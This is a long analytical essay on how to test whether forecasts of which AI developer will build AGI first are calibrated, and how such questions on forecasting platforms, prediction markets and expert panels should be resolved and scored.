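These numbers assume that the events are independent, which is rarely true of AI. One strong model can settle a dozen questions in the same week. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *r*, then *n* events carry as much information about calibration as this many independent ones:

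*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of just 0.1 between events, 20 events provide about as much information as 7 independent ones, and 170 provide as much as 9.5. No number of events would provide more information than 10 independent ones.

A multiple-choice question with six answers provides much less evidence about calibration than six separate events would. Each answer has its own probability, but only one can turn out to be correct.

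Forecasts can also be calibrated without being informative. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. One forecaster says 30% every time. Another says 10% for 60 of the events, of which 6 happen, and 60% for the other 40, of which 24 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second can tell likely events from unlikely ones, so her average Brier score is lower, at 0.30 against 0.42. An AGI poll that always gave five companies 20% each might be well calibrated without showing which company is most likely to be first.

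If one expert gave 40% to the developer that eventually builds AGI first and another gave it 20%, the result is twice as likely under the first expert's forecast, which is modest evidence that she forecast better. It won't show that either expert was calibrated, and it would prove a forecaster wrong only if they had given the winner 0%.

### Questions about who would win or lead

The ARC Prize is a yearly contest to solve a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. On Good Judgment Open's question about the 2025 contest, the winning answer, "Another organization", had 28% in the final crowd forecast. OpenAI had 29%, Google 17%, Anthropic and xAI 9% each, DeepSeek 6% and Meta 3%, which gives this Brier score:

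0.72² + 0.29² + 0.17² + 0.09² + 0.09² + 0.06² + 0.03² = 0.65

The crowd scored 0.65, which is better than the 0.86 that someone who knew nothing would have scored by giving all seven answers equal odds. The crowd would have scored 0.63 if OpenAI had won and 1.15 if Meta had. If the crowd's percentages had exactly matched the true chances, its average score would have been 0.79, so the 0.65 was partly luck.

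Individual forecasters did worse than the final crowd figure suggests. Only 23 people took part, and the most accurate beat the median score by an average of 0.89. Brier scores can't go below zero, so the median must have averaged at least 0.89 while that person was forecasting, which is slightly worse than the score for giving every option equal odds.

The contest's rules largely explain why an outsider won. ARC Prize (2025) ran the entries without internet access, which excluded systems accessed through an API, such as GPT and Claude. Entrants also had to publish their code and got only about $50 worth of computing. A company could not enter a model it kept private. The contest opened in March 2025 and the forecasting question in July, so forecasters could have checked the rules, yet they gave six famous developers a combined 72% probability. Many were probably forecasting which company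 had the best model.

In the results that ARC Prize (2025) announced that December, NVARC, a team from the chip maker NVIDIA, won with 24%. On a separate leaderboard without the contest's restrictions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result for a commercial model, 37.6%, and a system that the company Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%. A question about the "best" system on ARC-AGI-2 could thus reasonably have been worded in three ways, each with a different winner. A poll on AGI would likewise test whether forecasters read the rules as much as whether they are calibrated.

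Questions about the top place on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two anonymous answers, are closer to a race between the big companies. The final crowd forecasts on Good Judgment Open gave Google an 84% chance of being first on 30 September 2025 and a 93% chance for 14 November 2025, and Google was first on both dates. The crowd also gave a 95% chance that xAI would rank fifth or lower on 17 October 2025, which it did.

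These excellent results come from final forecasts made about a day before the deadline, when anyone could look up the ranking. Earlier forecasts were much less accurate. On the November question, which had opened 11 months earlier, the crowd's final forecast scored 0.01, but the best forecaster beat the median score by 0.52, so the median score must have averaged at least 0.52 while that person was forecasting.

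Forecasts made months ahead are a fairer test. At one point while Good Judgment Open's question about which company would be first on 16 May 2025 was open, the crowd gave OpenAI 57% and Google 14%. Google was probably first that day, because the background to the site's question for 22 May 2026 says it was first on 21 May 2025 with a model dated 6 May. On that later question, the crowd gave Google 52% and Anthropic 13% around December 2025. But Struct's copy of Polymarket's listings shows traders putting 96% on Anthropic being first at the end of May 2026. A price that high makes Anthropic the likely winner, though it doesn't confirm the result. Forecasters did better on Good Judgment Open's question for 29 May 2026. On its opening day in February, they narrowly favoured Anthropic even though Google was then first.

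| Date of the ranking | Favourite | When the crowd said so | First place | Brier score | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Google, 84% | At the close | Google | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 14 November 2025 | Google, 93% | At the close | Google | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 16 May 2025 | OpenAI, 57% | While the question was open | Probably Google | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 22 May 2026 | Google, 52% | About five months before | Probably Anthropic | 1.08 | 0.83 |
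| 29 May 2026 | Anthropic, 34% | Over three months before | Probably Anthropic | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Two of the three early forecasts scored worse than equal odds would have. That is a poor result, but it doesn't show bad calibration. The favourites had probabilities of 57%, 52% and 34%, so a well-calibrated crowd would expect between one and two of them to win, and one probably did. The last two questions also concern nearly the same event, so their results aren't independent.

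### The contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket

Real-money markets on the "best" AI could supply many more results, because Polymarket runs a new one every month. They use the same leaderboard, with small differences. Accrue's copy of Polymarket's December 2025 market specifies the style control setting, which corrects for the length and formatting of answers. It also breaks ties alphabetically, so Google would beat xAI in a tie.

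The lead can change within a month. Google was first on 5 February 2026, but the listing on Accrue shows that the contract on Google being first at the end of that month resolved No. Traders had put $22.5 million into that month's market.

An organiser who wants a calibration record from these contracts should note every company's price at a fixed time before each contract ends, such as 30 days. The last price is usually close to 0% or 100%, so it is a poor measure of foresight. Monthly markets give at most twelve results a year, and far fewer independent ones if the same company stays first from month to month. Adding Kalshi's markets would hardly help because they use the same leaderboard.

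Forecasts from two markets that are still open are examples of what to record. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reported that on 14 August 2026 Kalshi's traders gave Anthropic's Claude a 66.2% chance of winning at the end of December, OpenAI's ChatGPT 14.5% and xAI's Grok 9.4%. 吳's *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026) reported that in mid-October Polymarket's traders gave Google 70% and Anthropic 23% for the end of that month. The two forecasts are for different dates, so both favourites could win.

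A platform's overall record isn't enough to establish that its forecasts about AGI are calibrated. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket by subject, time to the outcome and size of trade, and finds that pooling subjects can hide large differences. Betting markets also tend to overprice unlikely winners and underprice favourites, though economists still dispute why. A good calibration curve built mostly on sport and elections therefore doesn't show that a little-known AI developer priced at 5% has a 5% chance of building AGI first.

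### Questions about AI progress

Forecasts about what AI will be able to do are less similar to the question of who will build AGI first, but more of them have resolved. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023) cites an analysis of 1,373 yes/no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The analysis compared Metaculus's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that estimates a probability from how often something happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. Alexander calls the AI improvement about half as big, though 0.88 is 70% of 1.25. The AI questions may have been harder, and 56 questions spread over ten ranges of probability average fewer than six per range, too few to assess calibration well.

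Collecting enough resolved questions to check calibration takes years. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously, according to Prieto (2023).

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gives a clearer picture of the direction of error. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the average probability that each group had given to what then happened on four tests of AI:

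| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. How much this counts against them depends on how correlated the four results were. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. If a single cause, such as faster progress across the board, decides all four, the chances could be as high as 2.3% and 8.6%. The results are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones, and a reasonable forecast can have a 2% or 8% chance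 of being this wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Individuals in both groups were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public, but they didn't beat the simple rules of assuming no change or continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend.

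The institute's newer panel, LEAP, seems to be making the same mistake. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But many of the panel's questions run to 2030, so this is only early evidence about its calibration.

None of this directly concerns who will be first, but errors about when AGI will arrive also affect forecasts of who will build it. A longer race helps companies that are now behind, so forecasters who expect AGI too late will tend to give today's leaders a slightly too low probability of winning.

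### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Alexander graded the answers in June 2023. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did well. By his count, six milestones came earlier than their median date and six later, and only one fell outside the range they were 90% sure of. They had expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by then, and it hadn't. Their median year for AI writing a good high school history essay was 2023, which was exactly right.

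The summer 2022 survey of 738 researchers looks much worse. Nine of its 32 milestones had been reached by June 2023, all earlier than the researchers' median dates. The researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so early. A well-calibrated group should expect at most about three such surprises among 32 milestones.

This result partly reflects when Alexander graded the forecasts. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so by June 2023 a milestone could have come early but not late. A count of nine early and none late was therefore partly guaranteed. The number of early milestones is better evidence, although five of the nine were met at once when ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

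AI researchers also misjudged the past, which is more worrying. An AI system had beaten top poker players in 2019, but in 2022 their median forecast for that milestone was 2027. The order in which they expected milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the order in which AI reached them. On this evidence, AI researchers are barely better than chance at predicting which task AI will master first, which is a little like predicting which company will build AGI first.

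The grading is rough and three years old. Alexander's table for 2016 counts two milestones as reached (transcribing speech as well as a human and building a 3D scene from a video) that his table for 2022 marks as not reached. The 2016 researchers gave 2026 as the median year for 15 of the 32 milestones, so a much better test of that survey is now possible. The many answers exactly ten years away also suggest that people were picking a round number. From 2016 to 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later, which fits the idea that many respondents name a comfortable distance from the present.

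### AI systems as forecasters

An organiser can now also ask an AI system for forecasts. Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AIs took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. One man in Texas built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute had suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on a regularly renewed set of questions.

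A forecaster's leaderboard rank doesn't measure calibration. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the share of correct answers depends on how hard the questions are, so forecasters can only be compared with one another. He asked two commercial systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. These forecasts are reassuringly consistent, but all three could be wrong.

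Profits are also weaker evidence than they seem. One developer reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, but with many people trying, the biggest winner will look brilliant even if much of the gain was luck. La Nación's *Los traders de IA ya están probando los mercados de predicción* describes a controlled test in which Arcada Labs gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade for 57 days in early 2026. All six lost money on Kalshi, between 16% and 30.8%. They lost less on Polymarket, where they traded for a shorter period and could choose their markets freely. These were general models, and specialised forecasting systems have improved since, so the results don't contradict the Metaculus Cup, but they do show that success depends on the set-up.

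For an AGI poll, the gaps in testing matter more than the victories:

- **Long horizons.** The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them over several years.
- **Conditional questions.** About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these, according to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog. Its researchers are preparing a new test. The questionnaire for the expert panel asks who will be first *if* AGI arrives by 2029, which is exactly this kind of question.
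- **AI progress.** In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. The blog counts this among their failures.
- **Their own makers.** OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build most of the models behind these systems, and all three are candidates. Whether a model favours the company that trained it appears to be untested.

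An organiser can easily check the last of these by putting the same question to models from several companies and comparing their answers the way it compares those of laboratory employees. Until there are better tests, AI forecasts should be listed separately and left out of the panel's average.

Asking a model to adopt a different view of AI progress doesn't solve the problem. Researchers whom Astral Codex Ten consulted said that a forecasting system told to assume fast progress raises its figures on every AI question without working out what would follow from that assumption.

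### Does skill on short questions carry over?

People who trust an AGI forecast because the forecaster has a good record assume that skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. This assumption has some support. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Careful habits also help at any range. Someone who reads a prize's rules before forecasting its winner will probably read the definition of AGI too.

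In the persuasion tournament, by contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. If the accurate forecasters had a shared insight into the distant future, their long-range forecasts should differ from everyone else's. One reply is that 38 questions are too few to identify the best forecasters reliably. Another is that accurate people may well be better at long-range forecasts but disagree among themselves for reasons the short-range questions don't test. Both replies are fair, but neither helps an organiser decide whom to believe.

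A more specific objection is that the habits of good forecasters work poorly in AI. Good forecasters usually start with how often something has happened before and adjust a little. In most fields this works better than reasoning from a broad theory, but in AI the theory that more computing power brings more ability has done better for years. Some researchers reply that this is one long run of bad luck, since all the questions depend on the same underlying progress, and that forecasters should expect a more normal record later. We can't tell from the 2022 to 2026 record who is right, because the outcomes are so closely correlated that a flawed method and a sound one with one piece of bad luck would have produced much the same results.

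Forecasting who will lead differs from forecasting how fast AI will improve, and the closest evidence on how well people do it is thin. When a leaderboard question is about to close, the crowd does well by reading the current ranking. Months earlier, the crowd's favourite lost about as often as the crowd expected. It is sensible to require panel members to have a good record on short-term questions, because someone who is careless about next month is unlikely to be careful about 2035. But that record isn't a reason to take a member's 40% for Lab A at face value. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts, which are needed to check calibration, among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, and skill at forecasting other subjects doesn't make up for it.

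### Building a record while the question is open

The panel can improve on this by answering more "who" questions. The questionnaire has one question per round about a named ranking. Suppose the organiser instead asks ten, covering different rankings, who will have the largest data centre, and which company will first reach a given score. Four rounds would produce 40 results. If results within a round have a correlation of 0.2 and the rounds are independent, the 40 results are worth about 14 independent ones. That's enough to detect the error if events the panel gives a 30% chance happen 70% of the time, but not if they happen 40% of the time.

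The organiser should also check that the panel beats a simple rule. One such rule gives today's leader a 48% chance of being first in six months and divides the rest equally between its two closest rivals, as in the earlier calculation for a lead that changes twice a year. If the panel's Brier scores are no better than the rule's, its expertise has added nothing on these questions.

Forecasts can also be checked before the outcome is known. If a forecast *p* uses the news correctly, its squared changes should add up, on average, to the fall in *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how uncertain the outcome is. For a forecast of 30% for Lab A, this uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, and reaches zero when the question resolves. Suppose the forecast goes from 30% to 50% and back three times as new models come out. Each of the six moves adds 0.2², or 0.04, for a total of 0.24, but the uncertainty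 is still 0.21. A single forecast can swing like this by chance, but if the same thing happens for most companies and over many months, people are overreacting to the news.

The Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI has had such swings. Alexander describes how the expected date moved from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, then later again, then sharply earlier in April 2022. By his account, users cut about 20 years from the forecast and added 15 back for almost no reason. The formula is for probabilities and doesn't apply directly to dates, but a crowd that changes its mind this much about when AGI will arrive could do the same about who will build it. Passing the check doesn't show that a forecast is calibrated, since a forecast that stays at the wrong figure for ten years also passes.

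## Deciding the outcome when the milestone is vague

A forecaster can judge the AGI race correctly and still get a bad score if the platform declares the wrong winner. Wording the question carefully reduces this risk, but someone still has to decide whether events meet the wording. Platforms mostly do this in one of four ways: they check whether a company has made a claim, look up a named data source, rely on one person's judgement, or ask a panel.

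### A company's claim

On Metaculus, RyanBeck (2024) asked in *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed* how likely a lab was to claim AGI in 2025. By late November 2025, the combined forecast of 371 people was 1%. Metaculus' copy of the question for a tournament of AI forecasters, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed*, resolved as No. The copy has 105 comments, but that isn't evidence of a dispute, because AI entrants often post explanations of their forecasts.

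Claims are easiest to check when the company controls the term. OpenAI decides which of its models is called GPT-5, so nobody could contradict it when it announced one. *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023) opened in March 2023 and resolved to 7 August 2025, a week before the crowd's estimate of 14 August. The yes/no version, *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (Metaculus, 2025), resolved as Yes the next day. The same release settled Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, which resolved as No on 8 August. That question counted press releases, blog posts and statements by key executives.

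Anyone can use the term AGI. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduces Kalshi's rules for a contract on whether any company will announce AGI before 2031. The company must state outright that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count, and neither does an announcement made before Kalshi issued the contract. At least two of the listed news sources must have covered the company, which excludes a firm that somebody registers just to make the claim.

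Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has several times made remarks that are hard to judge under rules like these. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." According to Fortune (2026), Fridman had asked whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang hedged his answer immediately afterwards. He used the term "AGI", but "we" could mean Nvidia or everyone who works on AI, and Kalshi's rules don't define an official announcement. A cautious judge would probably not count the remark.

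Huang's later statement is harder to dismiss because he reportedly made it on an earnings call, which is an official occasion. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia achieved AGI, again*, a news digest by AInauten, reports that he said on the August call that the company had "achieved AGI", then called the milestone "senseless". Read literally, Kalshi's rules would make this a Yes if the contract was already open, even though Huang didn't seem to think the claim mattered. But Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, says his last declaration before September was in March, which conflicts with the digest, so a judge should read the transcript of the call before relying on it.

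In September, Nvidia's Huang wrote on X that OpenAI's Astra had reached AGI. Roytburg reports that Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Huang's post would not count under Kalshi's rules because OpenAI would have to make the claim itself.

If a poll on who will first build AGI used Kalshi's rules, Nvidia could win because of one remark on an earnings call. Limiting the question to named AI developers prevents that result, but a developer could still win with an equally casual remark.

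Kalshi has a narrower contract with much shorter rules. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the contract resolves as Yes if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the only source. The rules don't cover a hedged statement or a remark by one executive. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* notes that a similar Polymarket contract relies on several sources but has no rule for when they disagree. If newspapers reported a claim that OpenAI then denied, holders of a crypto token might have to vote on the outcome.

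### A named data source

If a question names the data source that will decide it, companies can't settle it with their own claims. But the source may not record the event forecasters have in mind, as happened with the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

OpenAI announced that an experimental model had earned 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad's problems, enough for a gold medal (the programmer Simon Willison reproduced the announcement on his blog). A Polymarket contract on whether an AI would win gold that year drew 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. Yet in the last trades shown on Struct's copy of the contract's page, No shares sold for 99.9 cents on the dollar.

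The contract's small print probably explains this. It named two websites as its sources, and one of them had to show that an AI had won the challenge or prize described on that site. One was the site of the IMO Grand Challenge, whose rules called for the winning AI to be open source before the first day of the olympiad. OpenAI's model was private, and the company said it didn't plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months. A trader who had read only the contract's title could therefore have predicted the mathematical result correctly and still lost money.

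Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* had a broader rule. It accepted reports from reliable publications within a month of the contest, as long as the AI had the same time limits as the human competitors. OpenAI's result was much more likely to count under this rule.

Leaderboards cause smaller problems of the same kind. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* describes a day trader who noticed in August 2025 that others were misreading a ranking site in GPT-5's favour. He bought contracts on Google's Gemini at around 40 cents and sold them at 87 cents.

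Platforms also treat ties differently. Suppose Google and xAI share first place. Neither company's contract would pay under the Kalshi rule that a trader quoted on Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*. Both would pay under the rule in Struct's *Will Nvidia have a #1 AI model by June 30?*, which counts a tie as Yes. Only Google's would pay under the Polymarket contract that breaks ties alphabetically. The creator of the Manifold market first said he would either split the payout equally or follow Kalshi. When the trader pointed out that these were different outcomes, the creator chose the equal split.

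A source can also change while a question is open. On one leaderboard question, Good Judgment Open promised further instructions if the site changed how it presented its data. When the site changed its layout in May 2025, Good Judgment Open added a dated note to another question, naming the table it would use. Everyone could see the note almost six months before the outcome.

### One person's judgement

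The creator of Manifold's market on who would lead the AGI race at the end of 2025 planned to settle it by "subjective judgement of the quality of accessible models". A model the creator couldn't use would count only if there was another reliable way to judge its abilities. The rule left room to choose a company whose personal assistant seemed closer to AGI than any chatbot. In reply to a trader's question, the creator said Microsoft would count as the winner if it acquired OpenAI and then took the lead.

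But traders had no test they could apply themselves, so they had to forecast one person's opinion of the models as well as the models' quality.

The creator may also be gone by the time the question needs an answer. Manifold's market on whether OpenAI would claim or "hint at" AGI by the end of 2025 attracted about 1,800 traders. One of them worried that the clause about hints could produce a Yes even if OpenAI was only trying to get out of a contract. The creator had deleted their account, so the trader asked how to reach whoever would decide instead. The trader did not know how literally that person would read the criteria.

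Even a creator who stays active can change the criteria after people have bet. A trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* pointed out that developers would probably never exclude SAT questions from their training data just to satisfy Metaculus' criteria. Another replied that the creator now planned to go by expert consensus instead. That may well have been the more sensible test, but anyone who had bet on the strict criteria now had a bet on a different question.

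Deciding the outcome can be difficult even for people who judge only their own forecasts. The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence predicted in January 2026 that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She later decided she had been wrong, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### A panel of experts

Several judges can catch one another's mistakes, and the panel can continue if one leaves. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had two judges, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and would resolve as Yes if either acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In 2022 they had disagreed about whether an AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025. Christiano gave it a probability of less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%.

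Traders argued at length over whether a new model could qualify on the 2024 problems if it had never seen them. Christiano then wrote that he would judge only by the 2025 olympiad, with an AI built before it, and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree. His answer settled the argument while people could still trade. But both judges had published forecasts, so the ruling could affect their reputations. The market resolved on 9 December 2025, more than four months after the olympiad.

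A much more important panel was supposed to rule on AGI itself under an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. If OpenAI declared it had built AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Some of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, depended on the panel's decision. This was better than letting OpenAI decide alone, because it stood to gain from a Yes. But the announcement didn't name the panel's members or explain how they would vote or what test they would apply.

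The arrangement seems to have lasted about six months. In *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI*, Miller (2026) reported in April that the companies' AGI agreement had ended. Her article doesn't mention the panel, but the panel had little purpose without the agreement. It probably never had anything to verify, since ClearMarket still listed the contract on an OpenAI announcement as open in early June. A forecasting question that depended on this panel's verdict would have lost its judges, so an organiser who relies on someone else's panel needs a backup.

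Some forecasters have proposed a standing resolution council, a group that would settle many questions over the years. One list of AI questions prepared for Open Philanthropy uses this idea often. In one example, forecasters predict the council's best estimate of how much computation went into the largest training run, rather than the actual amount. The question then has an answer even if developers never publish the figure.

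The paper also notes that a council would not help with some questions, such as its own question about how much risk of human extinction would come from training runs of various sizes. A council might know no more about this than the forecasters, so its answer would just be another forecast. AGI is a better subject for a council if the members can test the system or read an evaluator's report before they rule.

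### A procedure for the judges

The model question includes a panel that rules when no evaluator offers the test. The panel could work under these rules:

1. The organiser names five judges and three appeal judges before the question opens. None of them may work for a listed developer, own its shares, or forecast or trade on the question.
2. Each judge decides alone and writes down the reasons before seeing the other votes. Three votes for the same answer decide the outcome.
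3. Before the opening, the judges rule on ten invented cases. The organiser publishes the rulings and rewrites any clause on which the judges disagreed.
4. While the question is open, anyone may ask for a clarification. The judges reply within 14 days, and the organiser adds the dated reply to the question. A reply may explain a clause but not change it.
5. After the ruling, forecasters have 14 days to appeal if they have new evidence or think the judges misread a clause. The appeal judges decide by majority.
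6. The platform annuls the question if no answer gets three votes, if two clauses lead to different winners, or if the evidence that the judges need never becomes public. Nobody may annul it because the outcome is unpopular.

Similar safeguards already exist for simpler questions. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Settlement Methodology and Data Conventions* covers contracts that depend on surveys and company reports about the use of AI. Two researchers work out each result independently, and their answers must match before settlement continues. The wording and thresholds stay fixed for the life of the contract, and employees may not trade on it. It is far easier to agree on a survey percentage than on whether AGI has been built, so an AGI panel needs practice cases even more. Huang's three statements would be good practice cases for a question about announcements.

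The voting rule strongly affects how often a panel reaches the right verdict. Suppose five judges decide whether a system meets the milestone, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A simple majority is wrong 6% of the time. Requiring four votes for a verdict reduces that to less than 1%, but leaves 26% of cases without a verdict. A rule like the one for Christiano and Yudkowsky, under which one judge's acceptance is enough, makes wrong acceptances more likely. If each of two judges independently has a 10% chance of accepting a system that didn't meet the milestone, there is a 19% chance that at least one does. If both have to accept, the chance falls to 1%, but the judges will also reject more systems that met the milestone.

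These figures are optimistic because judges who read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes. Choosing judges from different fields helps more than adding three more with the same background. On Metaculus, the organiser should ask the administrators beforehand whether they will follow the panel's ruling.

### What a 20% chance of a bad resolution does to a forecast

People who expect a question to resolve badly should account for this in their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives Lab A a 50% chance of being first, Lab B 30% and everyone else 20%. The table shows which forecast gives her the best expected score if there is also a 20% chance that the platform picks the wrong winner or annuls the question.

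| What she expects from the platform | Lab A | Lab B | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the right winner | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 20% wrong, with errors split evenly between the other two answers | 45% | 31% | 24% |
| 20% wrong, with every error in Lab B's favour | 36% | 50% | 14% |
| 20% annulled, whoever wins | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 20% annulled, but only when Lab A wins | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |

Random errors by the judges move a forecaster's best forecast towards equal shares. Errors that consistently favour one lab are worse because they can change which lab she puts first. If Lab B is good at publicity and the judges tend to believe it, her best forecast makes Lab B the favourite, although she still thinks Lab A is more likely to build AGI first.

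Annulling a question doesn't distort a forecast if annulment is equally likely whoever wins, because it only reduces the chance that the forecaster's score will count. But if Lab A is secretive, it might refuse to let anyone test its system, and the question could be annulled in some of the cases in which Lab A wins. If a forecaster expects Lab A to win in 50 cases out of 100, and the question is annulled in 20 of those 50, the platform scores her on the remaining 80 cases, of which Lab A wins only 30. Her best forecast is then 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%, rather than 50%.

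On a yes/no question, errors inflate small probabilities the most. If there is a 20% chance that the platform gets the answer backwards, the best forecast for an event with probability *p* is:

0.8 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*)

A start-up with a 5% chance of being first should therefore get a forecast of 23%, while a 50% chance stays at 50%. On a market, a contract's value also depends on what traders receive if the question is annulled. If they get their money back, the possibility of annulment doesn't change the contract's value, as long as annulment is equally likely whether or not the start-up is first. If an annulled contract pays 50 cents instead, a 20% chance of annulment raises the value of a contract on the start-up from 5 cents to 14 cents.

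A reader can't work backwards from 23% to 5% without knowing how likely forecasters thought an error was. The organiser can ask them how likely annulment is for each company if it wins, and how likely the ruling is to differ from their own reading of the rules. If they give high probabilities before the poll opens, the text needs more work.

### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions may never be settled. The platform could close before 2075, or the first AGI could remain secret. Researchers have therefore designed ways to reward forecasters without knowing the outcome.

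Ezra Karger and colleagues described reciprocal scoring in 2021. An organiser who used it for the AGI question would divide the forecasters at random into two groups that can't talk to each other. Each forecaster would predict the other group's median forecast for every company, and the closest predictions would earn the most. If a forecaster thinks the other group is as capable and well informed as her own, her best guess at its median is her own best estimate of the truth, so she has a reason to research the question carefully even though nobody will ever check the outcome.

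The researchers tested this method on questions that did resolve. People rewarded for predicting another group's forecasts were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcome. This is good evidence that the method can motivate forecasters, but the groups had access to much the same public information on these questions.

Reciprocal scoring works badly for someone who knows more than the other group. Suppose an engineer knows that Lab A's latest training run has failed and puts the lab's chance of being first at 10%. She expects the other group, which hasn't heard, to say 30%. To score well, she should answer 30%, so the forecast loses the most useful information either group has.

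The makeup of the other group also matters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts saw a much higher risk of human extinction from AI than the superforecasters did. An expert who had to match the superforecasters would have done best with a figure near theirs, whatever she believed. Assigning people to groups at random avoids a gap like this, but it doesn't correct an error that both groups share.

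### Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 as a way to reward honest opinions. It works like this:

1. Each panellist names the company that she thinks is most likely to be first.
2. She also predicts what share of the panel will name each company.
3. The organiser gives her a bonus if her answer is more common than the panel predicted, and a penalty if it is less common.
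4. She also earns more if her predicted shares are close to the real ones.

For the third step, the score for naming a company is ln(*x*/*y*), where *x* is the share of the panel that named it and *y* is the geometric mean of the panel's predictions of that share. Suppose 45% of the panel name Lab A, 30% Lab B and 25% Lab C, but the panel had predicted 55%, 20% and 25%. Everyone who named Lab B scores ln(30/20), or +0.41. Those who named Lab A score −0.20, and those who named Lab C score 0.

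Lab A is the most popular answer, so the method doesn't simply reward people for following the majority. It relies on people usually thinking their own opinion is more common than others think it is, because they count themselves as one example of it. Someone who favours Lab B therefore expects it to get more votes than the panel as a whole predicts, which gives her a reason to vote for it. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest. His proof assumes a large panel whose members start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned, and a panel of 50 people who disagree about how AI works may not fit that description.

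The best-known evidence for the Bayesian truth serum concerns honesty rather than forecasting skill. In a 2012 survey of about 2,000 psychologists, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec told some of them that truthful answers, as measured by the serum, would increase a donation to charity. In that group, 1.7% admitted to having falsified data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The psychologists already knew what they had done and only needed a reason to admit it, whereas a panellist who honestly thinks that Lab B will win may still be wrong.

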